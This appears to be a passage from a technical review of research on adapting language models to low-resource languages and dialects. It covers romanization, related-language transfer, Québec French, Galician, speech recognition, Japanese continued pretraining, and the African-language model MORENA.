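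Purkayastha and colleagues reported in 2023 that romanizing unknown scripts improved transfer in multilingual models. Tufa, Markov and Vossen (2024), in *Unknown Script*, confirmed this for Amharic. They took six models that had never seen the Amharic script and trained them directly on 1,750 labelled sentences, without continued pretraining. On labelling parts of speech, scored from 0 to 1, multilingual BERT rose from 0.23 in the original script to 0.84 in Latin letters, and English BERT rose from 0.24 to 0.82. English RoBERTa, however, rose only from 0.82 to 0.86, which is a reason to doubt that the benefit of romanization will last.

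RoBERTa's tokenizer, like those of Llama and Qwen, can fall back on bytes, but BERT's cannot. So for the BERT models, romanization mainly restored text the tokenizer had thrown away, and it should have less to restore for Llama or Qwen. Using bytes or characters doesn't guarantee good results, though, since a sixth model, which reads single characters, did badly in both scripts.

Zhang and colleagues tested whether the benefit remains in models that write text. They trained models from scratch on English, Spanish, Russian, Polish, Hindi, Urdu, Tamil and Malayalam, using either the original scripts, Latin letters, or the International Phonetic Alphabet (IPA), which writes words as they sound. They then trained each model on labelled examples in each test language. The table shows how well the largest models, with about a billion weights, recognised what a user was requesting, scored out of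 100. In the last column, the model learned the languages in their original scripts and switched to Latin letters only for the labelled examples.

| Test language | Original scripts throughout | IPA throughout | Latin letters throughout | Latin letters only at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eight pretraining languages, average | 82.9 | 84.5 | 84.9 | 64.0 |
| Bengali (new language, new script) | 59.2 | 68.4 | 70.1 | 58.6 |
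| Greek (new language, new script) | 61.5 | 71.0 | 71.3 | 61.4 |
| Arabic (new language, known script) | 57.5 | 61.9 | 64.7 | 49.6 |
| French (new language, known script) | 67.5 | 68.9 | 75.6 | 60.3 |

Models that used Latin letters from the start did best, even though the shorter text gave them a third fewer training tokens. In prompt-only tests, they already led at the checkpoints the team scored during pretraining. Bengali and Greek gained about ten points each. French gained eight, although it already uses the Latin alphabet, so removing the difference in script can't be the whole explanation. Perhaps the romanized models got more training on tokens made of Latin letters, since all eight languages used them. If the vowel-mark rule is what inflated the Hindi, Tamil and Malayalam text, some of the gain may also come from avoiding that tokenizer flaw.

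Switching late seriously hurt performance in languages the model already knew. Hindi fell from 84.7 to 57.1, presumably because the model had learned Hindi in Devanagari and had seen little of it in Latin letters. For Bengali and Greek, the late switch made almost no difference here and helped slightly on an inference test. With GPT-2 Large, an older model trained on English, the late switch raised the average from 45.0 to 60.9 and Malayalam from 26.0 to 60.3. The older findings therefore hold for models that lack the script, but not for multilingual models that already have it.

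The late switch in this experiment involved only labelled examples. A team adapting a model to Tibetan could instead continue pretraining on romanized text. Husain and colleagues did this with Llama 2 in 2024 and reported gains for languages that do not use Latin letters. Zhang and colleagues did not test that option, so their results are evidence against a quick conversion more than against romanized continued pretraining. Large models may also do some of the conversion internally. Jayakumar and colleagues cite a 2025 study in which the later layers of models trained mostly on English represented words in Latin letters before producing them in their native script.

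A shared alphabet also strengthens the influence of one language on the grammar of another. Issam, Semerci and colleagues (2026), in *A Study of Crosslinguistic Influence in Language Models*, trained small models from scratch on one language and added English a quarter or half of the way through. The models then had to pick the grammatical sentence in pairs of English sentences, with and without first seeing a translation of the correct one. They counted how often the translation turned a wrong choice into a right one, and the reverse.

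They repeated the experiment with romanized text for Arabic, Greek, Hindi, Japanese, Korean, Russian and Thai. Helpful and harmful changes both became more frequent, especially the helpful ones. The increase in harmful changes was not statistically significant, but seven languages are too few to rule out a real increase. The experiment measured only the effect on English, which has plenty of text, so it does not show that a model would learn Thai or Tibetan faster in Latin letters.

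### Facts, scripts and families

Facts also seem to cross more easily between languages with the same script. Goldman, Shaham and colleagues (2025), in *ECLEKTIC*, wrote 384 questions from Wikipedia articles that existed in only one of twelve languages. One asks who usually dubs Brad Pitt in German films (Tobias Meister). They translated each question into the other eleven languages and calculated a transfer score:

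transfer = questions answered correctly in both languages ÷ questions answered correctly in the original language

Google's Gemini 2.0 Pro, the best overall of the eight models tested, had a transfer score of 65.0%. Its score for individual language pairs ranged from 23.5% (Portuguese to Japanese) to 100% (German to Indonesian). Transfer was high among the seven languages written in Latin letters, including Indonesian, which is unrelated to the other six. It was also higher between Chinese and Japanese, which share many characters, than between Japanese and most other languages.

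The scores for single pairs are rough because there were only 16 German questions. Script is a plausible cause of the pattern, though. Many of the answers are probably names, and "Tobias Meister" is the same string in German and Indonesian, but the model has to spell it in another script in Japanese. Retrieval was also part of the problem. When the prompt told the smaller Gemini 2.0 Flash which language a fact came from, the share of questions it answered correctly in both languages rose from 34.5% to 41.4%.

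Languages that share a script also tend to be related, border each other and borrow each other's words, so in comparisons like this one, the effects of those other factors can look like effects of the script. Blaschke, Fedzechkina and ter Hoeve (2025), in *Analyzing the Effect of Linguistic Similarity on Cross-Lingual Transfer*, checked for this with simple topic classifiers that count short character sequences. They trained one classifier for each of 194 languages and tested it on all the other languages, then repeated the experiment after romanizing nearly all the text with uroman.

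The advantage of same-script pairs shrank after the conversion but did not disappear. The difference between the scores of same-script and different-script pairs fell from 0.51 to 0.37, on a scale where 0 means identical distributions and 1 means no overlap. The team concludes that part of the advantage comes from which languages happen to use which script, rather than from the script itself. Six of the seven Latin-script languages in the Wikipedia test are European, so only Indonesian can help separate the effect of script from that of language family, and it has borrowed many words from Dutch and English.

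Eight languages in this data have the same sentences in two scripts. Excluding Chinese, whose two versions share many characters, classifiers trained on one script and tested on the other scored between 8% and 26%, where chance is 14%. After romanization they scored between 14% and 51%, still well below the 58% to 74% they reached when trained and tested on the same version. Blaschke and colleagues attribute the remaining gap to missing vowels and the different conventions for converting each script.

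Anchors would help Tibetan less than they help most of the languages in these experiments, because its close relatives also have little text. Romanizing Tibetan would shorten the text and might expose some names and loanwords, but it would not reveal a large vocabulary shared with Chinese or English. Qwen2.5 had also already learned some Tibetan in its original script, and a late switch to Latin letters might erase part of that.

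## Related languages: Québec French, Galician and a fifty-language speech test

Tibetan's close relatives have little text, but many other low-resource languages have a well-documented relative. Galician is close to Spanish and Portuguese, and Québec French differs from the French of France mainly in its vocabulary, idioms and some spellings. A model trained on Spanish may learn Galician more easily than an unrelated language. Training on Galician might also improve the model's Spanish, or prepare it for a related language it was not trained on. Researchers call both effects transfer, but evidence for one is not evidence for the other. For example, the gain in Luganda after training on other Bantu languages shows only that training on some languages can help their relatives.

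### Québec French

Khan, Saidani and colleagues (2025), in *Low-Resource Dialect Adaptation of Large Language Models*, collected 86.6 million tokens of Québec French. About 60% came from Wikipedia, a newspaper and old books, and the rest mostly from forums and online comments. They used LoRA to train three models on this text, without adding any standard French: Llama 3.1 8B, Llama 3.2 1B and CroissantLLM, a French-English model with 1.35 billion weights. They scored each model before training and after three and six passes through the text.

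After six passes, the average score on four Québec French tests had risen by 1.7 points for Llama 8B, 1.2 for Llama 1B and 4.5 for CroissantLLM. On four general French tests, Llama 8B gained 13 points, CroissantLLM gained 3.5 and Llama 1B lost 8. All three got worse at answering yes-or-no questions about a passage. Khan and colleagues conclude that a large enough model can learn a dialect without losing older abilities.

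The scores are too low to support that conclusion. They are macro-F1 scores, which average the following quantity over all the possible answers:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

One test asks for the meaning of a Québec expression and offers ten definitions. It is scored by F1, which combines precision (how often the model is right when it picks an answer) and recall (the share of questions with that answer that it gets right). A model that always picks the same position has a precision of 0.1 and a recall of 1 for that position, which gives an F1 of 0.18. Its F1 for the other nine positions is zero, so its average is 1.8%. Llama 1B started at 1.83%. Llama 8B rose from 5.8% to 8.9%, still below the 10% expected from random guessing. Its general French gains have a similar origin, since its starting score of 34.4% on film reviews is about what a model would get by giving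 every review the same label.

A year later, Khan, Khoury and Kosseim (2026), in *When Does Continual Pre-Training Help?*, ran a better-controlled experiment. They chose the answer the model gave the highest probability, adjusted for length. With this method, Llama 1B now scored 31.9% on the same expressions before any further training. They adapted nine models with 0.5 to 14 billion weights on exactly 30 million tokens each and averaged the results over three random seeds. They also paired the Québec tests of grammar and expressions with standard French tests of the same skills. They report scores only from before and after training.

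The table gives the scores on Québec expressions and their changes in points after training on formal or informal text. The last column shows how training on informal Québec text changed scores on standard French expressions.

| Base model | Québec expressions, before | After formal text | After informal text | Standard expressions, after informal text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CroissantLLM 1.35B | 27.5 | +8.2 | +0.7 | +4.8 |
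| Qwen2.5 0.5B | 30.2 | +1.5 | −3.4 | +4.2 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 31.5 | +0.6 | −4.0 | +5.3 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 31.9 | +1.4 | −4.3 | +2.2 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 32.7 | +1.4 | −4.3 | +6.6 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 33.0 | +0.1 | −6.1 | +3.8 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 33.7 | +1.5 | −3.8 | +6.1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 35.9 | −1.4 | −3.3 | +5.7 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 39.1 | −2.2 | −7.8 | +6.5 |

Scores on Québec grammar never changed by more than two points. Khan and colleagues conclude that further training helps models that start out weak in the dialect and does nothing for strong ones. The two strongest models did get worse, but the rest of the pattern depends on CroissantLLM, which gained the most. Among the other models, Qwen2.5 7B gained as much as the much weaker Qwen2.5 0.5B. CroissantLLM is the only model in the group designed to be bilingual in French and English. Its larger gain may come from knowing standard French well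 and the dialect poorly. In that case, knowing a related variety made adaptation easier, but one model is too little evidence to tell. Khan and colleagues acknowledge that the small LoRA updates may also have been too weak to teach the larger models anything.

The kind of text mattered more than the amount. With a half-formal, half-informal mixture, CroissantLLM scored 33.7% on the expressions after 30 million tokens and 33.8% after 60 million. The team then removed one kind of text at a time from the full mixture while keeping the total at 30 million tokens. Without Wikipedia, the largest source, the score stayed at 33.8%, but without the books it fell to 28.3%, almost to its starting level. The books date from 1800 to 1960, and the team suspects they contain the traditional expressions the test asks about.

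Removing the books also produced the lowest perplexity on held-out Québec French, 10.5 compared with 15.9 for the full mixture. The held-out text comes from the same sources as the training text, so it probably contained no books either, which made it easier to predict. Choosing by perplexity would have favored the model trained without books, even though it had learned the fewest expressions.

CroissantLLM improved on Québec expressions, but its reading comprehension score fell from 56.2% to 37.7% after training on formal text. The comprehension test has only 178 yes-or-no questions. Guessing scores 50% and always giving the same answer scores 33.3%, so the model was barely better than guessing before training and mostly gave one answer afterwards. When standard French made up half of the training mixture, the comprehension score was 50.1% and the score on Québec expressions did not fall.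 Making a quarter of the mixture standard French worked as well as making a quarter of it mixed French and English, much as in the Swedish news experiment.

### Adding Galician, Swahili and Urdu

About 2.5 million people speak Galician. According to *Bertinho* (2021), linguists have traditionally classed its dialects as part of the same language as Portuguese, although modern Galician spelling is based on Spanish. Developers already use these ties. For example, one of the models in *Open Generative Large Language Models for Galician* (2024) started from a model for Catalan, Spanish and English.

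Owodunni and Kumar (2025), in *Continually Adding New Languages to Multilingual Language Models*, compared Galician with Swahili and Urdu. They trained Llama 3.1 8B on each language separately, using about 1.2 billion tokens. Llama officially supports two relatives of Galician (Spanish and Portuguese) and a very close relative of Urdu (Hindi), but no relative of Swahili. They used no replay, because most developers don't release their pretraining data and replaying text in every supported language takes more and more compute as the list grows.

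Their method, LayRA, puts rank-8 LoRA matrices in the first ten and last two of the model's 32 layers, trains the embeddings and output layer, and freezes everything else. The team chose those layers because earlier studies suggest that the middle layers work mostly in English. If so, a model can learn a new language in its outer layers while the frozen middle layers preserve its reasoning and its English.

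LayRA did limit forgetting. On an inference test in nine languages, Llama averaged 47.6% before training on Galician. Afterwards, it averaged 41.2% if training could change all the weights, 46.5% with LoRA in every layer and 47.1% with LayRA.

The evidence for these particular layers is weaker. Owodunni and Kumar tried training different numbers of first and last layers on Swahili, and the averages on each test stayed within about two points of one another. Training the first ten and last six layers gave slightly higher scores on all four tests than the combination they chose. They did not try training only the middle layers, which would have tested the theory more directly.

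The table shows Llama's accuracy in each new language before and after training with LayRA.

| Test (score for guessing) | Galician | Swahili | Urdu |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inference (33%) | 47.6 → 54.0 | 39.2 → 45.3 | 36.4 → 41.0 |
| Recognising paraphrases (50%) | 63.6 → 65.3 | 61.0 → 61.2 | 54.3 → 54.9 |
| Cause and effect (50%) | 57.6 → 63.2 | 55.0 → 64.6 | 58.8 → 61.0 |
| Choosing a story's ending (50%) | 64.5 → 69.9 | 55.9 → 63.7 | not tested |

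After training, the model scored higher in Galician than in Swahili on three of the four tests, but it had also started higher in Galician. Its scores rose more in Swahili on cause and effect and on story endings, and about as much on inference. So a closely related language seems to have given the model a better start in Galician without helping it learn much more from the same number of tokens.

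Urdu gained the least on inference and on cause and effect, despite its closeness to Hindi. Owodunni and Kumar blame Llama's tokenizer, which breaks Urdu's Perso-Arabic script into many fragments. As evidence, they cite Qwen 2.5 7B, which supports Arabic. Training all the weights on Urdu raised Qwen's inference score by 10.3 points and Llama's by only 3.3. On paraphrases, though, no version of Qwen gained more than half a point in Urdu.

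The three languages differ in more than script. The team trained Llama on the same number of tokens for each, but that number holds less Urdu text than Galician. Llama had probably seen different amounts of the three languages in its original training. Swahili has many English loanwords, which the team thinks helped. Some tests are machine translations because not every test exists in every language. With only one language of each kind, the experiment can't separate the effect of having a related language from these other effects.

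### What happened to the relatives

The same runs also show what training on a new language did to languages Llama already knew. The table gives inference scores with LayRA.

| Language tested | Before | After Galician | After Swahili | After Urdu |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spanish | 51.3 | 50.6 | 47.4 | 43.8 |
| French | 50.1 | 46.2 | 49.2 | 50.0 |
| Hindi | 49.0 | 48.1 | 46.8 | 42.0 |
| English | 54.9 | 55.8 | 54.2 | 57.1 |

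Training on a new language did not improve the model's scores in any related language. Spanish lost the least after training on Galician, so a close relative may have protected it a little. But Galician training lowered French by almost four points, more than training on either of the unrelated languages did, and it lowered Italian from 72.6% to 60.2% on the cause-and-effect test. Hindi did worst after training on Urdu, the language closest to it. Perhaps a model uses many of the same weights for two related languages, so changes made for one disturb the other.

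Owodunni and Kumar also write that Galician training improved English on several tasks. In their results for Llama, English improved only on the inference test and fell on the other three, by about two points at most.

The team measured these effects only before and after training, and only on languages the model already handled. Training on one language might do more for a related language that the model hardly knows. To find out, researchers would have to train a model on the first language and then the second, and compare it with a model trained only on the second.

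### Forty languages first, then ten more

Zolkepli (2026), in *Low Language Transfer Speech-to-Text*, ran an experiment of this kind on speech recognition, with 50 low-resource languages in 11 writing systems and at most 1,000 transcribed clips per language. Zolkepli set aside ten languages at random, trained four multilingual models on the other forty, and then trained them on the ten with 25, 100 or 1,000 clips per language. For comparison, Zolkepli trained copies of the original models on only the ten. The score is the character error rate, roughly the share of characters a model gets wrong.

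Training on the forty languages gave some models an advantage on languages they had not been trained on. OpenAI's Whisper small was 11.0 points ahead of its original version, and a larger Whisper model was 1.9 points ahead. Alibaba's Qwen3-ASR gained nothing. Meta's MMS, whose new output layer could not produce text before training, reached an error rate of 32.9%.

The head start disappeared once the models had clips of the new languages to learn from. Zolkepli trained each model with two random seeds, which gives eight comparisons for each number of clips. With 25 clips per language, the models with the extra training were behind in seven of the eight, by up to 1.7 points. With 100 or 1,000 clips, they were sometimes ahead and sometimes behind, never by more than 1.9 points.

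The early lead probably came mostly from habits that a few clips can teach, such as writing in the right script. In the main experiment, where models trained on all fifty languages at once, many at first wrote languages with non-Latin alphabets in the wrong script. After one pass through the data, 13 models used the right script in every clip. The pretrained models had also already learned a great deal about speech, so training on forty more languages may have had little left to add. Versions with random starting weights, trained on the same clips, ended at least 60 points behind the pretrained ones.

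"Faster" here means with fewer clips. Zolkepli compared each model at its best point in training, so a model with a head start could still have reached that point in fewer steps.

Zolkepli drew the ten languages at random, so this experiment tests broad experience with other languages more than the help of a close relative. In *Evaluating the Effect of Linguistic Relatedness on Cross-Lingual Transfer*, Florian, Amol and colleagues (2026) tested relatedness directly by training Whisper small on one African language and then on Luganda. Before any training on Luganda, the version trained on Soga, a related Bantu language, had a word error rate of 93.9%, compared with 118.9% for the original model. (The rate can exceed 100% because extra words count as errors.) After one hour of Luganda, the rates were 68.2% and 71.2%, and after ten hours the original model's rate was slightly lower.

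The team repeated the test with two other target languages and three other models. After one hour of the target language, it made no practical difference whether a model had first trained on a related language, an unrelated one or none. But the team counted differences of up to five points as negligible, so it could have missed a small benefit.

### From speech back to text

These results apply only partly to text models. A speech recogniser learns to turn sounds into letters from transcribed recordings, which it can do without knowing many facts or understanding what the speaker means. A text model has to learn what words mean and how they combine, and related languages share many words and much of their grammar.

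A text experiment did find a lasting benefit from training on a related language first. Kunz, Debess and Simonsen (2025), in *Family Matters*, adapted two small English models, with 135 and 360 million weights, to Faroese, which about 70,000 people speak. Some versions trained first on Danish, Swedish, Norwegian or Icelandic. All versions then made five passes over the same 95 million tokens of Faroese. With all weights free to change, the larger model reached a perplexity of 4.20 when it went straight from English to Faroese, 3.74 when it trained on Danish first and 3.69 when it trained on Icelandic first. Training on Icelandic first also raised the average score on choosing the better of two Faroese sentences from 89.2% to 91.5%.

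Comprehension improved less reliably than grammar. The team ran five tests of grammar and five of comprehension on both model sizes, each trained with and without LoRA. Starting from Icelandic beat starting from English in 17 of 20 grammar comparisons but only 11 of 20 comprehension comparisons.

The Faroese runs that started from a related language also had billions of extra tokens of training, and the team did not run a control with the same amount of text in an unrelated language. Their runs on two other languages come closer to that control. For Northern Sámi, starting from its relatives Finnish or Estonian gave a lower perplexity than starting from Swedish or Norwegian, which its speakers live alongside. For Upper Sorbian, a Slavic language in Germany, Czech and Polish worked better than German.

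The choice of base model may explain the disagreement better than the difference between speech and text. The Faroese models had trained on English text, so they could learn a lot from Icelandic. The speech models had already trained on many languages. Kunz and colleagues tested no multilingual base models, and the advantage of a related language may be much smaller for a text model already trained on Danish or Icelandic.

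## Japanese: local knowledge, and adaptation compared with training from scratch

The Faroese models learned from 95 million tokens of text. For *Continual Pre-Training for Cross-Lingual LLM Adaptation*, Fujii, Nakamura and colleagues (2024) extracted about 312 billion characters of Japanese text from public web archives. A shortage of text can't explain what a model adapted to Japanese fails to learn, so the Japanese projects show more clearly what continued pretraining itself can teach.

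### Swallow: a hundred billion tokens

The Swallow models are Llama 2 models of three sizes, adapted to Japanese. Each was trained on about 100 billion more tokens, ten times as many as in a Basque run. The training text was 90% Japanese and 10% English, because this mixture scored slightly better on Japanese tests than an equal split in a short trial. Adding 11,176 Japanese tokens to the vocabulary reduced the number of tokens in the Japanese text by 56%. It made no consistent difference to most scores, but summaries got 5% to 15% worse.

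| Test in Japanese | 7 billion weights | 13 billion | 70 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Encyclopedia questions (NIILC) | 34.1 → 59.7 | 41.7 → 64.0 | 52.6 → 69.6 |
| Questions that combine several facts | 42.4 → 50.8 | 44.2 → 50.6 | 46.6 → 62.9 |
| Common sense (guessing: 20) | 38.5 → 48.1 | 70.0 → 78.4 | 86.9 → 93.5 |
| Reading comprehension | 79.2 → 85.7 | 85.3 → 90.1 | 90.8 → 91.8 |
| School mathematics | 7.6 → 12.4 | 13.2 → 20.4 | 35.6 → 48.4 |
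| Translation from English | 17.8 → 25.1 | 21.5 → 27.2 | 26.4 → 30.4 |
| Translation into English | 17.4 → 15.1 | 19.8 → 17.7 | 24.0 → 23.0 |
| Summaries | 19.1 → 18.3 | 21.4 → 21.7 | 23.6 → 22.7 |

Scores rose most on the encyclopedia questions, which the models had to answer in their own words. Summarization scores hardly changed, and translation into English got a little worse, whereas in Xhosa it had improved the most. This is probably because Llama 2 could already read Japanese well enough and lost some of its English. Its average on six English tests fell by two to five points. In separate runs, the team mixed in 22 million Japanese-English sentence pairs, which improved translation in both directions but had no consistent effect on anything else.

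Fujii and colleagues scored the models about every 20 billion tokens. The average Japanese score rose at every checkpoint up to 100 billion tokens, with the largest gain in the first 20 billion. The curve doesn't show which ability improved first, because it averages all the tests and the first checkpoint already comes after twice as much text as a whole Basque run. The team also tracked five inference tests but dropped them from the evaluation. On three of them, the small Swallow model gave the same answer more than 95% of the time, and on two the score jumped by about 40 points during training as the model's most common answer changed.

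Swallow also did better than three Japanese models trained from scratch. The 7-billion-weight version averaged 39.4 against 31.0 for calm2, and the 13-billion-weight version averaged 46.3 against 28.9 for LLM-jp and 29.2 for PLaMo. Much of that lead comes from the common-sense test, which accounts for about seven of the 17 points between the larger models. All three models trained from scratch scored between 22.0 and 22.7 on it, barely above guessing, possibly because they failed to pick up the answer format. On questions that combine several facts, they were within three points of Swallow.

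### The 2026 re-evaluation

*Toward LLMs Beyond English-Centric Development* (Takase and Honda, May 2026) compared four newer adapted models with their base models on five tests. Two of these, school mathematics and a hard multiple-choice exam, were translated from English and are meant to be language-neutral. The other three cover knowledge of Japan: the encyclopedia questions, the Japanese-culture part of a multiple-choice exam, and a question set called JAQKET.

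| Adapted model | Japanese tokens added | Mathematics | Translated exam | Encyclopedia | Culture exam | JAQKET |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swallow 8B (from Llama 3.1) | 210 billion | 53.2 → 60.0 | 28.7 → 36.2 | 30.7 → 58.3 | 71.6 → 85.7 | 27.5 → 65.5 |
| ABEJA 32B (from Qwen2.5) | 70 billion | 76.0 → 32.8 | 61.2 → 58.1 | 26.8 → 42.5 | 84.3 → 90.9 | 49.9 → 70.5 |
| ELYZA 32B (from Qwen2.5) | 20 billion | 76.0 → 69.2 | 61.2 → 62.9 | 26.8 → 36.2 | 84.3 → 87.3 | 49.9 → 61.7 |
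| Bakeneko 32B (from Qwen2.5) | 18 billion | 82.4 → 84.0 | 51.0 → 64.9 | 35.4 → 32.3 | 84.3 → 83.5 | 48.4 → 51.2 |

Three of the four models improved on every test about Japan, while Bakeneko gained only on JAQKET. The language-neutral results are mixed and depend partly on the instruction tuning that all four models received after the Japanese text. Bakeneko's 14-point gain on the translated exam is measured against the raw Qwen2.5 that its developers started from. Alibaba's own instruction-tuned version scores 61.2 on that exam, so the Japanese training may have added little.

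ABEJA's low mathematics score of 32.8 comes from prompts whose solved examples reason in Japanese. With examples that reason in English, it solved 83.2% of the same Japanese problems, more than its base model's 71.2%. It could understand the questions and do the sums, but something in its training had damaged its ability to write out a solution in Japanese in this format. A test that used only Japanese reasoning would have wrongly suggested that the model had forgotten mathematics.

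### New facts, or access to old ones

Suppose a model can't say, in Japanese, who founded a certain temple, but can after continued pretraining on Japanese text. It may have learned the answer from that text. Or it may have already learned the answer from an English page but been unable to retrieve it when asked in Japanese, in which case the continued pretraining gave it access to a fact it already had.

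If continued training improves the model's access in Japanese to facts it already knows, its Japanese score should rise towards the base model's English score on the same questions and stop there. Larger models should gain more, because they have more stored knowledge to reach. If continued training instead teaches new facts, the gain should depend on how much Japanese text the model reads and what that text is about, and larger models should gain less, because they already know more.

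The mathematics results fit the view that continued training gives a model access in Japanese to abilities it already had in English. Before training, the three Llama 2 models solved 14.1%, 24.0% and 52.8% of the problems on an English test from which the Japanese one was translated. After training, the Swallow models solved 12.4%, 20.4% and 48.4% of the Japanese problems, or 85% to 92% of those scores. The gains in Japanese grew with the size of the model, from 4.8 points to 12.8. Swallow's English scores fell to about the level of its Japanese scores, so the language gap had closed and the remaining shortfall was due to forgetting. Fujii and colleagues instead conclude from this fall that English reasoning had not fully transferred. In the re-evaluation, the newer Swallow behaved similarly on the translated exam. Its Japanese score rose by 7.5 points while its English score stayed at about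 43%, which halved the gap between the languages.

The results on encyclopedia questions are more consistent with the models learning new facts. The gain shrank with model size, from 25.6 points for the smallest Llama 2 to 17.0 for the largest. When two other teams adapted Mistral 7B and Qwen 7B to Japanese, encyclopedia scores roughly doubled, from 27.2 to 55.7 for Mistral and from 23.8 to 50.2 for Qwen, while mathematics scores fell slightly for one model and substantially for the other. Results on questions that combine several facts don't clearly fit either pattern, because the largest model gained most. There are only 120 of these questions, and they require reasoning as well as knowledge.

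In the re-evaluation, the average gain on the three tests about Japan was 26.6 points for the model with 210 billion added tokens, 14.3 with 70 billion and 8.1 with 20 billion. We would expect this order if the models were learning new facts from the added text. But Bakeneko, with 18 billion tokens, gained nothing on average, so the recipe or the choice of text must matter too. In the Québec French experiment, removing old books from the mixture erased the gain on traditional expressions, which also suggests that the choice of text matters.

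None of this evidence is conclusive. Fujii and colleagues show that training turned many encyclopedia answers from wrong to right and few from right to wrong, which they take as evidence of new knowledge. But the same pattern would appear if training had only given the model better access to knowledge it already had. The direct test would be to translate the questions about Japan into English and put them to the base model. If Llama 2 already answered them correctly in English, the Japanese text mostly improved access. Neither team ran this test. Names would complicate it, because models transfer them less reliably between scripts.

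Facts can also become harder for a model to recall. The smallest Swallow model's score on English trivia questions fell from 62.7% to 48.4%, even though a tenth of its training text was English. The largest model's score fell by only five points. The experiment also doesn't show whether a little English training would bring back the lost answers.

Sakajo, Sakai and colleagues (2026), in *Multilinguality of Large Language Models From a Structural Perspective*, studied a Swallow model made from Qwen3 8B. For each layer, they linked a sentence's tokens into a tree by joining those with the most similar internal representations, then counted the edits needed to turn one tree into another. Japanese sentences produced clearly different trees after the Japanese training. The distance between the trees for Japanese and English sentences stayed the same, and the similarity of the sentences' average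 representations, which was already high, stayed roughly the same. So the training changed how the model processed Japanese without bringing Japanese closer to English. This is only weak evidence against the idea that the training just improved access to what the model already knew, because the trees show how tokens group together, not what the model knows.

The same paper reports that perplexity fell from 17.77 to 14.14 on Japanese but rose from 50.97 to 91.03 on Chinese, which shares many characters with Japanese. On German and Indonesian it rose by less than two. The Chinese scores vary enormously from sentence to sentence, so a few sentences with very high perplexity could explain much of the rise.

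### What the Japanese training costs

Fujii and colleagues recommended adaptation as the cheaper way to a good Japanese model. Takase and Honda, who work at CyberAgent, the company that trained calm2 from scratch, dispute this. They define the cost of training as

cost = number of weights × number of tokens

and compare it with test scores across adapted models and models trained from scratch. Scores on the language-neutral tests rise in a straight line with the logarithm of the total cost, whatever the language of the text. On the tests about Japan, adapted models look like a bargain if the total is what counts, because they score far above other models of similar cost. If only the Japanese tokens count, the bargain disappears and the adapted models fall along the same line as the rest. Takase and Honda conclude that adaptation has no cost advantage over training from scratch, even for cultural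 knowledge.

This calculation requires knowing how many Japanese tokens each base model had already been trained on, which Meta and Alibaba don't publish. To estimate this, Takase and Honda generated 100,000 texts from each model with an empty prompt and counted how many were in each language. About 1.8% of Llama 3.1's texts were Japanese, which implies that it had been trained on some 274 billion Japanese tokens, more than the Swallow developers later added. They checked the method on Llama 2, whose developers published the language shares of its training data, and found a rank correlation of 0.77 to 0.80 between the estimated and published shares. This shows that the method ranks languages in roughly the right order, but not that the 1.8% figure, on which the calculation depends, is accurate.

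The line for Japanese training compute also explains only 57% of the variation in scores, and some models fall well off it. ABEJA fits well. Including the tokens used to train its base model, its Japanese training compute is about 6.8 × 10²¹, and it averages 68.0 on the tests about Japan. Sarashina2.2 3B, trained from scratch with a large share of Japanese text, used 7.0 × 10²¹ and averages 67.4. But Swallow 8B averages 69.8 with 3.9 × 10²¹, about half as much as Sarashina.

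The larger objection is that a team adapting Llama 3.1 pays only to train on the added text, because Meta has already paid for the training that gave the base model its mathematics and general knowledge. The developers of Sarashina had to pay for those as well, and only about a fifth of their training text was Japanese. For a team with a fixed budget, adaptation is therefore still the cheaper way to get a model that is good at everything. The re-evaluation's narrower point seems right, though. A model needs a lot of Japanese text to learn about Japan, whether it is trained from scratch or adapted from a strong English model.

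### MORENA and the case for starting over

Training from scratch also lets a team build the tokenizer around its own languages. *The African Language Tax* (2026) gives the number of tokens a text needs in each language relative to English. With Llama 3.1's tokenizer, the ratio is 2.0 for Swahili, 2.4 for Yoruba, 2.9 for Zulu and 9.7 for Amharic. With Google's newer Gemma 4, it falls to 2.5 for Amharic but only to 2.6 for Zulu. Vocabulary expansion can lower these ratios in an existing model, usually with some loss of quality, whereas a new model doesn't need its tokenizer repaired and has no earlier abilities to forget.

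Vambo AI, a South African startup, took this route with MORENA, a model with 1.5 billion weights. It covers English, French and 12 African languages, including Shona, Hausa, Zulu, Tswana and Nigerian Pidgin. Udinmwen (2026) reported the launch in *Africa's AI moment has arrived* for TechRadar, and 葉 (2026) relayed the figures in Chinese in *非洲本土AI模型MORENA問世 擊敗科技巨頭展現成本效益*. According to the developer, MORENA predicts African text at 1.408 bits per byte, better than 25 other models. Gemma 3 needs 1.39 times as many tokens as MORENA for the same text, and Llama 3.2 needs 1.53 times as many. A Gemma model with 12 billion weights uses about 11 times the computation and predicts the text less well. Training MORENA took about 22,000 hours on Nvidia A100 chips and cost an estimated $40,000.

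If those figures hold, a small company can build a model that users can afford to run and that predicts text in the company's own languages better than much larger models do. The developer also reports a version that works offline on a laptop, which matters where internet connections are poor. But good text prediction doesn't guarantee good exam scores, as the Basque runs showed. allAfrica's *South Africa's Vambo Ai Launches Model for African Languages* (2026) reports that the company recommends fine-tuning MORENA before use.

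The developer's closest comparison is with Lugha-Llama, which Buzaaba and colleagues adapted from Llama 3.1 8B. With about a fifth of the weights, MORENA did better in eight of the 12 languages and worse in four. But Lugha-Llama is easy to beat, because it trained on only 10 billion tokens, while the later models of Yu and colleagues trained on 26 billion.

Training from scratch was not especially light on computation either. Fujii and colleagues report about 10,400 A100 hours for training the smallest Swallow, which has nearly five times as many weights as MORENA, on 100 billion tokens. At that rate, training an 8-billion-weight model on 26 billion tokens would take about 3,000 hours. MORENA's advantage would be that it takes less computation to run once trained.

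A fair comparison would take an open model of MORENA's size, such as Qwen2.5 1.5B, and adapt it on MORENA's training text for the same 22,000 hours. Both models would then predict text from sources neither had trained on, and take the same tests of translation, exam knowledge and mathematics. The adapted model would probably lead in mathematics, since in the African experiments the final scores followed the base model's ability in English. The result on local knowledge is harder to guess.

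One of the company's claims looks doubtful. Its co-founder Isheanesu Misi calls MORENA the largest open African model trained from scratch, and more than three times the size of the second largest. According to its model card, *Aura-1B* has 1.0 billion weights and was trained from scratch on 21 African languages, although users have to accept conditions before downloading it.

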